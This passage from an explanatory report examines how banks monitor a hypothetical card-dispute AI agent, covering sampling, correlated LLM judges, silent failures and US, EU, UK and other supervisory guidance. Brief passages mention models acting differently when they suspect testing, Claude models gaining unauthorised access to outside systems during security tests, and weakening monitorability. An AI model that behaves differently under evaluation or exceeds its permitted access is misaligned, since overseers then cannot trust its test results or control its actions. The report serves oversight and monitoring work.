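Sycophancy was at least measurable. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Other harms go uncounted because nobody has looked for them. In spring 2025, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Later that year, the company analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That share is tiny, but it was equivalent to about 560,000 people. (The estimate does not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed.)

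The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a broad list of what there is to monitor. For its report AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, used three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories, which the dispute desk might translate as follows:

| Category | A question for the dispute desk |
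|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still decide disputes correctly? |
| Operational | Do the model and the transaction lookup respond on time? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand a refusal well enough to challenge it? |
| Security | Can a fraudster's letter manipulate the agent? |
| Compliance | Do replies meet the legal deadlines? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do wrongly refused customers fall into debt? |

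Most of the bank's metrics belong to the first two categories. Step counts, retries and error rates are easy to collect, but the bank can find out whether customers understand a refusal only by asking them. Workshop participants called this problem the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is plentiful.

Participants also complained that they had no agreed standards for monitoring methods and often didn't know what to measure. They found it hard to set baselines and to detect drift, partly because they lacked good ground truth. The report collects opinions and published remarks, so it shows which problems practitioners recognise but not how common or serious each one is.

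### Averages that hide a group

Suppose 5% of the bank's disputes arrive in a language other than English, and the agent makes serious errors on 15% of them. If the rate on all other disputes is 1.3%, the overall rate is still the approved 2%:

0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 1.3% = 2.0%

In a typical week, 75 of the 200 customers with serious errors belong to a group of only 500. The overall rate could also hide a sudden rise in one group's errors. If the agent had started with a 2% error rate in every language and then reached 15% in this group, the overall rate would have risen only to 2.65%, which is within the tolerance.

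The bank can easily detect this if somebody thinks to split the results by language. A random sample of 500 cases contains about 25 from this group, and four errors among those 25 give a 95% Wilson interval of 6% to 35%, which is above 2%. But the bank can't test every combination of characteristics, because five languages, eight kinds of dispute and three ways of contacting the bank make 120 groups, with an average of about four sampled cases in each. It must also decide how large a gap between groups it will accept, which the 3% tolerance doesn't specify.

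It can be hard to foresee which groups a fault will affect. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a live agent system that had to identify a client from partial details and chose a different client with a nearly identical record. Every later step processed the wrong client's profile correctly and passed its own checks. The fault affected only clients with near-duplicate records, so overall accuracy did not reveal it, and it took several days to find. The dispute agent could make the same mistake with two customers who share a name.

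In another of Pandey's cases, an access-control service answered the same request differently depending on whether it came through a web page or from other software. Each channel looked acceptable by itself. The engineers found the inconsistency only by sending matching requests through both.

### Rare and severe errors

Suppose that about once a week, or once in 10,000 cases, the dispute agent tells one holder of a joint account the new address of the other, who has fled an abusive partner. A weekly random sample of 500 cases has a 5% chance of including that case, so investigators would take 20 weeks on average to see the first one. It would then add one to that week's count of about ten serious errors, just as a wrongly refused £20 charge would.

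The bank can fix the counting problem by requiring an immediate response to any error of this kind. To find such errors sooner, it has to search all the cases, and the search can miss some too. This happened to Anthropic in 2026, when it searched for security tests in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first automated scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which led Anthropic to three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and a fourth incident was among them.

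Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic could filter this way because it already knew what kind of incident it wanted to find.

### Judges with the same blind spots

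An LLM judge can grade every case, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked a wrong answer as correct when it matched their own. This inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's provider.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong about 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives the number of independent judges that the panel was worth:

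9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Suppose the bank uses two judges that each miss 20% of serious errors. If their misses were independent, 4% of the errors would get past both judges, or eight of the 200 in a week. With a correlation of 0.391 between their misses, about 10.3% would get past both, or 21 a week.

A different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, another type of automated grader. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of these shared "errors", but the study could not separate the possible causes.

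A judge is more useful if it has evidence that the agent lacked. If the legal team sends the current policy directly to the judge, the judge can catch an agent that still follows the old 120-day limit.

### Right decisions with wrong explanations

Checking decisions against ground truth will not reveal an agent that decides correctly but gives the wrong reason. Pandey reports such a case in a risk-scoring system. It flagged the right cases, but the software that explained its decisions attributed them to geography, when the real cause was the behaviour of the people scored, which correlated with their location. As a result, compliance documents misdescribed how the system worked, and engineers spent time investigating the wrong factor.

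Pandey reproduced the problem with a simulated risk model that depended mostly on how quickly transactions followed each other and hardly at all on geography, but a faulty explanation ranked geography first. Removing geography from the input changed the model's prediction by less than 4%, while removing transaction pace changed it by 45%. This comparison showed that the explanation was wrong, even though the accuracy of the model's decisions never changed. Pandey chose how much each factor counted, so the experiment shows that the check can work but not how often explanations are wrong.

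Suppose the agent at the dispute desk has learned to refuse badly written letters. When such a letter also arrives after the 90-day limit, the agent refuses it and cites the limit. An auditor who reads 50 of these refusals will find 50 correct decisions with sound reasons and conclude that the agent applies the time limit properly. The auditor has no reason to suspect that the agent will also refuse a badly written letter that arrives on time.

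The bank can adapt Pandey's check by changing the fact cited in the explanation. It could take a refused case, move the purchase date so that the dispute is within the time limit, and run the case several times. If the agent still refuses, the time limit was not the real reason, or not the only one.

Pandey argues that in regulated work, a right decision with a wrong explanation is more dangerous than a wrong decision with a right explanation. That seems too strong, because a wrong decision harms a customer immediately. But the bank has a good chance of finding wrong decisions in its weekly sample, whereas a wrong explanation can lead an auditor to approve the agent for cases it will handle badly.

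### Records that show no fault

In another of Pandey's cases, a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out. The software filled the gaps with stored or default values, so the agent received records that looked complete and approved some requests it should have refused. The system's logs showed no failures. Engineers could find the fault only by comparing the service's slow periods with changes in the agent's decisions.

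Pandey also describes a system that had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When it was busy, it stayed within the limit by skipping part of its work, so its response times looked healthy even though it was doing a worse job.

Comparing records is harder when different organisations hold them. Participants in the NIST workshops had trouble keeping logs across distributed systems. At the dispute desk, the agent team may store the traces, while the provider knows which server answered and another department knows when the transaction lookup slowed down.

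The monitoring software can also fail without anyone noticing. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The developers discovered that 67 of their automated checks had been running empty commands for months and testing nothing. In another incident, an error page got into the agent's source material, and the agent sent the user a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" as news (Hugging Face hosts AI models).

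A chart showing zero false claims of filing looks the same whether the software checked 10,000 replies or none. The bank should show the number of replies checked beside the number of false claims found. It can also plant a reply with a known false claim every day and confirm that the check flags it.

### Metrics that teams learn to satisfy

Workshop participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose the head of disputes has a target to reduce how many refused cases customers reopen. The team shortens the agent's replies and drops the paragraph on how to appeal. The dashboard correctly shows fewer reopened cases, but customers are worse off because the replies no longer tell them how to appeal.

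Pandey describes a similar case in a content-ranking system. Clicks rose for weeks while session quality and user trust declined. Click data was available immediately, but the signs of decline came later and belonged to other teams.

Pandey simulated an agent's outputs becoming much less varied while holding accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88. *Evaluation Blindness* cites the result as empirical data, but the simulation illustrates a possible failure and is not evidence that it happened.

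A model may also behave differently when it is being measured. If it often considers that it may be under test, its test scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves with real customers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

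### Alerts that nobody owns

An accurate alert is useless if nobody reads it or nobody has the authority to respond. In one of Wu's incidents, a component couldn't find a file and switched to a cruder mode. It recorded the switch in its log, but nobody read the entry for five days.

In larger organisations, the evidence is also split between teams. Pandey notes that engineers and product managers often watch different dashboards, check them at different intervals and share no procedure for raising concerns. At the bank, the agent's developers might see a small rise in refusals while the complaints department sees a few more angry letters from customers of one merchant. Neither change would cross a threshold, but together they would justify reading some traces.

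Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring detected an anomaly. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The bank's alarm plan already names someone, but the bank must also give that person the power to restrict the agent.

### What automation does better

These limits don't justify replacing dashboards with people, because software can check every case instead of a sample. It can check an agent's claim that it filed a dispute against the disputes database in seconds, before the customer sees the reply, and it doesn't get tired. Reading the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work, at one minute per transcript. People also make mistakes when they review an agent's work.

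Wu's study is the strongest evidence here for having people read an agent's output, but it also shows that they can be slow to catch failures. Someone viewing the output from a user's perspective discovered about 70% of the silent failures, which had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks all kept passing through most of the incidents. The 70% figure exaggerates people's advantage over software, because the study included only failures that the automated checks had initially missed. It also covers one system with one human operator, who classified the failures with help from Claude.

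Automated checks were much better at stopping known failures from recurring than at preventing new ones. In a review of 15 incidents, Wu found that the governance checks had prevented none of them the first time but would block 87% of them from happening again.

Wu then tried to automate the human reader (*Mechanizing the User's Eye*, 2026). Five fixed rules search the agent's output for signs of earlier failures, such as error codes in a news summary. If a rule finds a match, an LLM judge reads the text and must quote the words that show the problem. The software discards any quotation that does not appear in the text. Wu's reason for this safeguard is that the judge once invented a defect.

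In tests on past incidents, the rules caught all six known patterns and raised no false alarms on four harmless examples, but they missed all four patterns that Wu had held back as new. Of the 24 incidents in the full collection, 16 had left no trace in the output. During 12 days of live use, the system flagged nothing, so Wu could not calculate how often its flags were right. The system also had ten silent failures during development, including a live mode that did nothing.

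These numbers are small, but they support having software check for every known fault daily so that people have more time to look for new ones. NIST's report lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question and does not propose an answer.

### Better instruments or better judgement

Most of these failures call for both, in different proportions:

| Failure | What better instruments can do | What someone has to judge |
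|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured harm | Count it once someone has described it | What counts as harm, and where to look for it |
| Average that hides a group | Split the results and sample small groups more heavily | Which groups to compare and what gap to accept |
| Rare, severe error | Search every case for known signs | Which errors require action after a single case |
| Judge with the agent's blind spots | Use separate evidence, such as the disputes database | Whether the policy that both models read is right |
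| Wrong explanation | Change the stated reason and rerun the case | Whether the real reason is acceptable |
| Incomplete log | Record missing and stored values, and plant known faults | Very little |
| Metric that a team has learned to satisfy | Add a measure that the team doesn't control | Whether the metric still reflects what customers need |
| Alert without an owner | Send it to a named person and a deputy | Whether to restrict the agent |

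The bank should repair its logs first, because the work is mostly technical and every other check depends on them. Splitting results by language also takes little work.

Detecting a failure can become easier to automate over time. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on testers' impressions to notice sycophancy, which a test can now measure. But such a test would not have fully settled whether to release the update. Somebody still had to weigh good scores against the doubts of experienced testers, and a dashboard has no metric for how much those doubts should count.

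## What do supervisors expect of monitoring?

Supervisors are the public agencies that license and inspect banks. Most of them leave much of the decision about how to monitor an agent, and who should judge the results, to the bank. Federal guidance on models in the United States excludes agents, and the framework that national bank examiners received in November 2026 sets no expectations for banks. The European Union has binding rules on human oversight, but only for certain uses. The bank in the example works in pounds and would look to British supervisors first, but the same dispute desk would have different duties in Ohio or Toronto.

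### The American guidance on models

For fifteen years, large American banks followed SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The letter made "effective challenge" a standard term and recommended that banks review each model at least once a year.

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance. The Federal Reserve published it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

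The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The dispute agent might fall outside the definition even without the footnote, since it produces decisions and letters rather than quantitative estimates.

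This creates odd boundaries at the dispute desk. If the agent reads a fraud score from an ordinary statistical model, the guidance covers the score but not the agent that acts on it. The guidance probably covers a simple classifier that searches replies for false claims of filing, but it doesn't cover an LLM judge that does the same job.

The guidance is also not enforceable. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor model risk management. For card disputes, the law is the greater constraint. Federal regulations on credit cards and electronic transfers require banks to investigate errors that customers report within set periods. A bank whose agent refuses valid disputes may break those regulations, whether or not the agent counts as a model.

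The agencies state that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for tools outside the guidance. A bank therefore can't treat the footnote as permission to run its agent without controls. But the statement doesn't help the bank decide how many cases to sample or who should approve a new version.

In April, the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. The request would invite comments but would not itself extend the guidance to agents. Agents were still excluded in November, when the OCC described the April principles as applying to models that are neither generative nor agentic.

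### What the guidance recommends for ordinary models

A bank can still apply the guidance's methods to its agent. Validation usually comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the Federal Reserve recommends informing the people affected and adding controls, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. The guidance no longer generally recommends a yearly review, because how often to validate depends on the model's purpose, the available data and how often the model changes.

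The agencies have also become more flexible about validators' independence. SR 11-7 generally called for validators who neither developed nor used the model. The new guidance puts the rigour of the review above the bank's organisational structure. This could help a small bank with few experts, but it also makes it easier for banks to let an agent's developers approve their own work and claim that the review was rigorous.

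Effective challenge limits that freedom to some extent. It means critical analysis, from a model's development through to its monitoring, by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. If a validator finds that the agent has been promising refunds within five days and the head of disputes ignores the finding, the bank lacks effective challenge because the validator has the expertise and independence but not the standing.

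Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened in the real world. At the dispute desk, this includes the merchants' responses and, because those arrive late or never, the investigators' decisions on a random sample. A dashboard that shows only step counts, population stability and token probabilities cannot provide outcomes analysis, because none of these is an outcome.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. The streaming company's price rise is one such change. The guidance does not list a supplier replacing the model behind the same name, but it separately recommends monitoring whether bought models remain accurate, fit for purpose and reliable. It acknowledges that a supplier may not share its code, data or methods. A monitoring plan may also include procedures for responding to problems,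 and the bank's triggers would belong there.

The guidance lets a bank do much less for a model it considers immaterial, meaning one with little effect on important decisions. The bank may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that make it more important. An agent that decides 10,000 disputes a week would be hard to classify as immaterial. An agent that only drafts internal summaries might qualify, but not if staff start using those summaries to refuse customers.

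The guidance recommends specifying which people are responsible for development, validation and monitoring. Internal audit, the bank's own inspection department, then checks whether they follow a sound process, generally without repeating their work. The guidance does not require a signature for any of these steps.

### The framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 2026) covers much of what the April guidance left out. The OCC issued it on 4 November 2026 to help examiners assess banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" in line with a presidential order. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and covers uses such as customer service, so it would apply to an American bank's dispute agent.

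The framework has 16 components. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, with a system's technical sophistication mattering less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance would exclude both, the agent because it follows fixed rules and the model if it is generative.

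Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the components in more detail. Six of them bear most directly on running and monitoring the dispute agent:

| Component | What a bank may do | Example at the dispute desk |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted use | Record what the agent may do, which systems it may use, and when staff should review or suspend it | The agent may file and refuse disputes but not issue refunds |
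| Risk classification | Consider consequences, reversibility, autonomy and permissions, before launch and after material changes | A refusal ranks as riskier than a filing because it stands unless the customer complains |
| Human involvement | Have people approve actions first, or monitor them with the power to intervene | Staff approve refusals of subscription disputes |
| Performance monitoring | Match metrics, thresholds and escalation to the consequences, and look for rare events as well as averages | A 3% tolerance, and an immediate response to any disclosure of an address |
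| Operational resilience | Document and test how to detect, contain and recover from failures | Staff rehearse taking over the agent's cases |
| Reporting | Report owners, significant changes, exceptions, incidents and compensation to customers | A monthly report lists customers repaid after wrongful refusals |

The other ten components include privacy, cybersecurity, suppliers, testing, documentation, and internal audit and independent challenge. The OCC does not set one level of independence for every system, and more serious uses may warrant more independent validation. Morrison Foerster adds that a bank may adapt the frequency and independence of its checks to systems that change quickly, give varying answers or depend on models that a supplier keeps updating. A rented agent works under these conditions, which the April guidance hardly addresses.

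The framework distinguishes two kinds of human involvement. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, how many actions it takes and whether they are reversible.

The number of cases makes human oversight difficult at the dispute desk. If staff had to approve each of the 3,000 weekly refusals and spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 500 hours a week, or about 13 full-time employees. Monitoring the agent as it works is no easier, because it handles 10,000 cases a week, or about one a minute, day and night. A person watching a screen has little chance of stopping a wrongful refusal before the customer receives it. The bank could hold risky refusals for a day to give staff time to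 check the suspicious ones.

The framework's attention to rare events is one of its most useful features, because weekly sampling could take months to catch an event such as an agent giving a customer's new address to an abusive partner. Morrison Foerster describes real-time observation of the running system as one way to look for such events, so automated monitoring has a substantial role in the framework.

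### How much force the framework has

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Examiners must adjust their work to how material each use of AI is and, for community banks, to the bank's size and complexity. They must not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so if an agent wrongly refuses a dispute, that is an operational or compliance failure, as it would be if an employee had refused it.

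Most of the framework's statements about banks use "may" or "could", but in the introduction the OCC states that banks should identify, measure, monitor and control the risks from AI under their existing risk management frameworks. It leaves the content of those frameworks to the banks.

The OCC's guidance may have more influence in practice than its wording suggests. According to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026), banks typically comply closely with this kind of guidance even though it is not legally binding. An examiner who has read about rare harmful events is likely to ask how the bank looks for them, so it makes sense for the bank to prepare an answer. The guidance does not, however, require a particular metric, sample or committee.

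Because the framework is influential but doesn't set clear duties, banks may apply it too strictly or too loosely. A cautious bank may carry out all 16 components for a harmless drafting tool because nobody has told it that it can do less, while another may do very little and cite the disclaimer. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, so a bank should record which version it used to design its controls.

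### State examiners and their questions

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, released its own guide on 16 September 2026. According to its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the guide helps examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that it contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, but many of the largest have national charters, and the OCC supervises those.

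The state guide covered generative AI seven weeks before the OCC's framework did. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that federal model-risk guidance leaves out generative systems, while the state guide includes them. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision, with more concrete expectations about how banks document its use, manage its risks and protect consumers.

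Federal examiners started asking banks about AI before they had a framework for it. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators were raising AI in routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October the Federal Reserve and two other leading regulators were questioning banks about advanced models. Its unnamed sources said the questions included Chinese technology, the use of agents in cyber defence, and whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

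Most of these questions seem to concern cyberattacks and financial stability, not the share of disputes an agent gets wrong. But the question about control applies to any agent. A good answer would be a record of the last time the bank paused its agent, including how long this took and how many cases staff handled in the meantime, since a screenshot of a dashboard would show only that the bank can monitor the agent.

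American officials disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation for low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). State attorneys general want Congress to be stricter. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance.

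### Binding duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main legal duties on monitoring apply only to high-risk systems, which would include a lending agent but probably not the dispute agent. For lending, these duties start on 2 December 2027. The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A lending agent that took 40 steps and showed its overseer only a green tick would probably not meet these requirements.

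Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Financial institutions, including banks, fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, so what they must monitor depends partly on banking supervisors.

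Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. Six months is too short for comparing an agent with its baseline. A bank that approved its lending agent in January and deleted the traces in July would have no baseline in December, so it should keep the approval records for as long as it uses the agent.

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. A bank that builds a lending agent and puts it into use under its own name is both provider and deployer, so all three articles apply.

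None of these articles sets a maximum error rate or a sample size. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but the provider chooses the figure. A bank could assign a trained overseer, keep its logs and follow its plan while its agent made many mistakes, and a regulator would have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

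In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model is broader than the American one because the output can be qualitative. A dispute agent that turns letters into decisions would probably count, although the statement predates most such agents and was not written for them.

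SS1/23 expects the bank to validate its models independently, monitor their performance and re-validate them periodically. It also expects the bank to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. This matters more in Britain than in many countries, because regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility. But that manager oversees the framework for all the bank's models and may never have seen a trace from the dispute desk.

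A newer text, Guideline E-23 from Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated financial institutions. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Under the guideline, an institution should identify an owner for each model, have independent reviewers assess the model, monitor it against set criteria, and have a process for responding to breaches. An owner for each model is more useful at the dispute desk than one executive for all of them, because it is then clear who should receive an alert about the agent.

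In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover generative AI and agents. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risk. They set out responsibilities for the board and senior management, and call for an inventory of AI uses, an assessment of how important each one is, and controls that include human oversight and monitoring after launch. The authority's guidelines are not law, but how well an institution follows them can affect its risk rating. By contrast, the American agencies said in April that they would not criticise a bank for ignoring theirs.

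### Brokers and the written record of review

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American securities brokers, applies its existing rules whatever technology a firm uses. If the bank's brokerage arm let an LLM agent answer customers' letters, it would be as responsible for the replies as if an employee had written them.

In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA listed risks particular to agents. An agent may act without human approval, go beyond what its user intended, or take so many steps that its decisions are hard to trace. FINRA suggested that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, tracking their actions and deciding where to put a human in the loop. The report creates no new legal requirements.

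The binding provision, FINRA's Rule 3110, is older. It requires firms to supervise their business and to have registered principals, who are licensed supervisors, review correspondence with customers. Firms can decide how much correspondence to review based on risk. The record of a review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on significant problems. Merely opening a message does not count as a review.

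That is more specific about human review than anything in the bank guidance. It ties a named person to a particular piece of evidence and allows for the possibility that someone clicks through messages without reading them. It still can't show how carefully a reviewer read a message, and it applies only to securities firms. But a bank could use the same format for its weekly sample of disputes with little extra work, since its investigators already record their decisions.

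### When the agent decides what people see

Human oversight can fail even when a capable person is available, if the system controls when that person is called. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, Shankar S criticises the board's examples of oversight for this reason. In one, people intervene when the AI's outputs have a low confidence score. In another, a customer-service system alerts staff only when software detects that the customer is frustrated. Shankar argues that the board leaves out the key criterion, which is whether oversight is independent of the system it oversees, and that this criterion matters more as systems become more autonomous.

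The objection is strong for confident errors. A wrongly refused customer may show no frustration, and the agent may have been 99% confident, as it was in 30 of the 110 errors in the earlier subscription dispute example.

Shankar also lists cases where an agent calls a person because an accuracy metric has crossed a limit or a user has asked. These are harder to criticise in general. The accuracy figure is independent of the agent if it comes from investigators who read a random sample, but the objection applies again if it comes from the agent's own confidence. A user's request is independent as long as the agent can't ignore it.

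This is one respondent's argument, not a supervisor's position, but it identifies a gap in rules that require a human overseer without specifying how cases reach that person. A bank can fill the gap by choosing some cases at random and others through checks against the disputes database, so that the agent's assessment of its own work doesn't determine every case that people see.

### Is a dashboard enough?

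Whether a dashboard alone falls short of what supervisors expect depends on the text:

| Text | Who it applies to | Does it cover agents? | Human review or oversight | Named responsibility | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks over $30 billion; not enforceable | No | Recommended | Recommended | None |
| OCC 2026-54 | OCC examiners; sets no duties for banks | Yes | Suggested | Suggested | None |
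| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; law | Yes, if the use is high-risk | Required | Required for oversight | Provider's declaration |
| SS1/23 | UK banks with approved capital models; guidance | Probably | Independent validation expected | Senior manager expected | None |
| E-23 | Canadian federally regulated institutions, from May 2027; guidance | Probably | Independent review expected | Model owner expected | None |
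| Singapore's 2025 proposal | Financial institutions; guidelines | Yes | Proposed | Clear roles proposed | None |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US securities brokers; binding rule | Yes, whatever the technology | Required for correspondence | Registered principal required | Written record of review |

A dashboard that nobody oversees would not be enough for a high-risk system in the EU, because Article 26 requires oversight by people with competence and authority. A broker that relied on such a dashboard to review its correspondence would also break FINRA's rule. The British and Canadian texts expect independent validation or review, which software can support but can't fully replace. No text in the table prohibits an American national bank from monitoring its dispute agent with a dashboard alone, but the bank would risk harming its customers and doing poorly in its next examination, and it could break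 the law if the agent mishandled disputes.

Adding a person may meet the EU's requirement without solving the problems that a dashboard leaves, because a trained overseer who can stop the system might still watch only charts and never read a dispute. The American guidance on ordinary models is better on this point, because its outcomes analysis requires evidence about whether decisions were right. Unfortunately, that guidance excludes agents, although it describes this requirement most clearly.

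Rules that require a signature on monitoring evidence are rarer still. Under the EU Act, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, signed by a person whose name and function are stated. The provider must keep the declaration up to date, but nobody has to sign the weekly error count or the reading of particular traces. For remote biometric identification, an especially sensitive use, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't require either of them to sign. FINRA requires a chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes for compliance and supervision, but the certification doesn't cover the accuracy of any agent.

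## What does human sign-off add, and when is it only a signature?

An attestation chain is a sequence of named people, each of whom signs that they examined specified evidence and reached a stated conclusion. Banking guidance doesn't use the term, and none of the main supervisory texts requires one for an agent. It is a proposed way to make decisions that a dashboard can't make, such as whether an error rate within tolerance is acceptable when many of the errors affect one small group of customers.

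*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. A chain of sign-offs would record who checked what and what they concluded.

### A chain for the dispute agent

Suppose the bank renews its approval of the dispute agent every three months. The agent's owner signs for the evidence, confirming that staff drew the sample at random, that no traces are missing and that the list of changes to the agent is complete.

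A validator who did not build the agent signs a statement that this evidence is sound. The validator recalculates the error rate, rereads some of the cases and considers whether the tests could have revealed the most likely faults. An executive with the power to stop the agent then reads both statements and signs to approve its continued use. Internal audit, which doesn't approve the agent, picks an old statement once or twice a year and checks whether the records support what each person signed.

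The executive's statement might look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Agent | Card-dispute agent 4.2, with the model snapshot of 14 September 2026, instructions version 31 and the policy documents of 1 October 2026 |
| Period | 2–29 November 2026 (40,000 cases) |
| Cases read | Investigators read 2,000 random cases and found 44 serious errors |
| Error rate | 2.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 2.9%; the tolerance is 3% |
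| Open exceptions | 14 of the errors were among the 100 sampled disputes in languages other than English. Staff will approve refusals in this group until the agent passes new tests |
| Examined by the signer | The owner's and validator's statements, and 20 of the 44 errors with their traces |
| Decision | The agent may continue to file and refuse disputes, with the restriction above |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or earlier if a trigger requires re-validation |
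| Signed | A. Morgan, chief operating officer, 4 December 2026 |

If the statement expires before anyone renews it, the agent should move to a restricted state, as it does when nobody answers an alarm in time.

### What a signature can add

In this example, disputes in other languages make up 5% of the sample but account for 32% of the serious errors. A dashboard can show both figures, but it has no metric for whether the bank should accept them for another three months. Morgan has to judge whether the agent is fit for this use, given the restriction and the harm a pause would cause.

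Signing also makes a particular person responsible. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. It also points out that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but that neither was designed to challenge anyone.

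A person who must sign has a reason to ask questions beforehand. Morgan has to read 20 errors before signing, and might notice that the agent keeps misunderstanding dates in Polish letters.

The signed statement is also a record that someone can check later. If auditors discover that staff left difficult cases out of the sample, the owner signed a false statement and the validator failed to notice. A vaguer statement, such as "I am satisfied that controls over the agent are effective", is much less useful because it would be almost impossible to prove wrong.

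A signature adds very little if the signer saw nothing that could have changed the decision, or had no power to refuse.

### Evidence that others can check

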